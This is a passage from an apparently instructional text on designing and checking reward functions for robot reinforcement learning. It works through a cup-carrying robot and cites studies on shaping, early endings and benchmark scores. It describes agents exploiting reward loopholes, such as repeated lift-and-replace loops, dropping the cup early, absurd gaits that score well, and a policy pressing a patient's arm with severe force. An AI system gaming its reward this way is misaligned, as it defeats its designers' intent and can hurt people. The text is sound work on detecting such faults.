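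The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.042) but is based on very few people. The comparison group's average of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20 are what we would see if one person's lander always succeeded and the other four always failed. The coefficient also saved little work, since people who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The researchers therefore developed a smooth version of the score that a program can use to learn the reward from a person's preferences.

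The coefficient gives every wrong pair the same weight, however serious the mistake. It also covers only the listed episodes, so a progress weight of 1.5 gets a perfect score on the four cup trips. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes how designers make sure a reward works in the scenarios they have in mind, but the learner then meets new ones.

Adding difficult scenarios may not be enough to expose a bad reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a driving reward that led the car to crash on a fairly empty road with only two other vehicles.

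After training some policies, designers can check a reward against recorded episodes as well as imagined ones. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated design methods, describes one called CARD. Before training on each new reward, CARD checks whether it ranks successful recordings above failed ones.

### Loops, early endings and single moves

To look for loops that yield a net reward, the designer takes each positive reward, finds the quickest way to undo whatever earned it, and adds up the rewards for the round trip. In the cup example, walking a metre forward and back earns 1 − 1 = 0 before discounting. But if the episode continued after delivery, the robot could keep lifting the cup and putting it back, earning another 10 each time. At one round trip every two seconds, with γ = 0.99, the discounted rewards from the first delivery onward would total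 about 55.

A loop with a positive total isn't always a fault, as the corridor potentials showed, so the designer should compare the returns of whole episodes to check whether it is one.

This search misses loops that depend on physics the designer didn't foresee. If a trained robot does something odd, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded episode of it, changing the episode as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole.

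To check for early endings, the designer lists every way an episode can stop and calculates the return for reaching each one as fast as possible. Dropping the cup immediately returns −5, which is worse than standing still. Suppose the designer then adds a penalty of 0.2 per second to discourage dawdling, with a time limit of 60 seconds. Standing still now returns −12, so dropping the cup immediately is better. A careful 40-second delivery is still the best of the three at 14 − 8 = 6, but an agent that can't yet deliver will learn to drop the cup.

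Removing early endings from training can also do harm. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position*, removed design choices one at a time from three simulated robot tasks and tested the trained policies in environments without these aids. Training without early endings reduced a humanoid's score from 7,554 to 705 and a robot hand's from 38,777 to 0, but hardly affected a four-legged robot's. The designer therefore has to check whether a policy can gain reward by ending an episode early, but should not assume that removing the early ending would make the task easier to learn.

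In the last check before training, the designer picks a few single moves that are clearly good or bad and sums the native and shaping rewards for each. Carrying the cup level toward the table should earn a positive total, and tilting it should earn a negative one. If a chair blocks the way, stepping back to go round it earns a negative total while waiting earns 0, so the reward at first wrongly favours waiting.

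A good move doesn't always need a positive reward, since even the best moves average zero reward when the potentials are the true values. The designer should therefore compare the rewards for moves available in the same state, as well as checking their signs. This check shows only whether the immediate reward is right for the moves tested, so it can't reveal a problem that appears several steps later.

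### Separate curves for native and shaping rewards

During training, the program should record native and shaping rewards separately. A total return that rises while the native return stays flat or falls is a warning sign. With the first version of the cup reward, a robot might stand still at first and then learn to hurry 3 metres and drop the cup. Its total return would rise from 0 to 1, which looks like progress, but the separate curves would show the shaping return rising to 6 and the native return falling to −5.

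Designers should compare rewards by the native return alone, which requires separating the native reward from the shaping reward. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers with shaped driving rewards, and none described this separation. When success is rare, however, the native return may stay flat for a long time under both good and bad shaping, so designers can't use it to tell them apart early in training.

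A good native return may also depend on the learner's settings. Booth and colleagues trained a Q-learner on 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water task and ranked the rewards by performance on the native task. The rankings with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Changing the learning rate or the algorithm also reordered the rewards considerably.

The participants' choices had the same weakness. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layout, 15 had tried another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the rewards they submitted may still have suited those. A designer who wants to reuse a reward should repeat the comparison with another algorithm or discount factor.

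### Varying the amount of shaping

The designer can also train with the shaping reward multiplied by 0, 0.1, 1 and 10, and compare the native returns. The run at 0 has no shaping, so it is the baseline for judging whether shaping helps. If the native return drops sharply as the multiplier rises, the learner may be giving up part of the task to collect shaping rewards.

In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of shaping the reward for a simulated humanoid that had to run and turn at requested speeds. They used three shaping terms, for staying upright, keeping the body at a height of 0.6 metres and keeping the leg joints regular. One version gave the robot the value of each term at every step, while the other used the same terms as potentials. They trained each version ten times, along with a version without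 shaping, and compared them by the baseline reward alone.

With potential-based shaping, the robot learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher return. Results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. The gain in speed may be small because the researchers had already tuned the baseline reward until the robot could run reasonably well without shaping.

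Varying the weight of each shaping term from a tenth to ten times its usual value made the difference between direct and potential-based shaping much clearer. Potential-based shaping worked consistently across this range. Direct shaping reduced the baseline return at high weights, especially with the term for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the usual weights, direct shaping held the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, close to the target, while potential-based shaping let it run at 0.639 metres.

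These results don't test the exact potential formula, because Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping reward to make training more stable. The reward they used can be split into two parts:

Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) = [γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)] + (1 − γ)Φ(*s′*).

The bracket is ordinary potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct bonus. With the learner's γ of 0.99, that bonus is only one-hundredth of the potential. The upright term usually had a weight of 1 as a potential and 5 as a direct reward. Even at ten times its usual weight, the potential version contained a direct bonus with a weight of only 0.1. This helps explain why the potential's scale mattered so little, although the guarantee about the best policy no longer held.

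In later tests by Park and colleagues, the value of shaping depended heavily on the task, though they did not compare potential-based with direct shaping. When they replaced the shaped rewards with sparse ones, the robot hand's score fell to 0, while the humanoid's fell only from 7,554 to 5,237. The four-legged robot's score fell from −45 to −2,789. A designer therefore can't assume from one robot's results that another needs the same amount of shaping, or that it needs any.

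### When the native reward is wrong

Checks that rely on native return cannot detect a fault in the native reward itself. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports on 67 policies for simulated humanoid tasks, trained with automatically designed rewards. Nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple policies by hand and found that hopping while facing backwards, or rocking in place, could earn comparable scores. A designer can run the same test before training by scoring a few absurd behaviours with the native reward.

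Watching the trained robot helps, but some failures don't show on video. In the same study, a robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well on its task but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers judged from video whether each policy had completed its task. Their ratings correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on object-handling tasks, but at only 0.36 on assistive tasks and 0.26 on humanoid tasks, where success often depended on forces or speeds that are hard to see. A designer should therefore measure such quantities directly. For the cup robot, this means weighing the water left after each delivery, since a full cup and an empty one can look the same from across the room.
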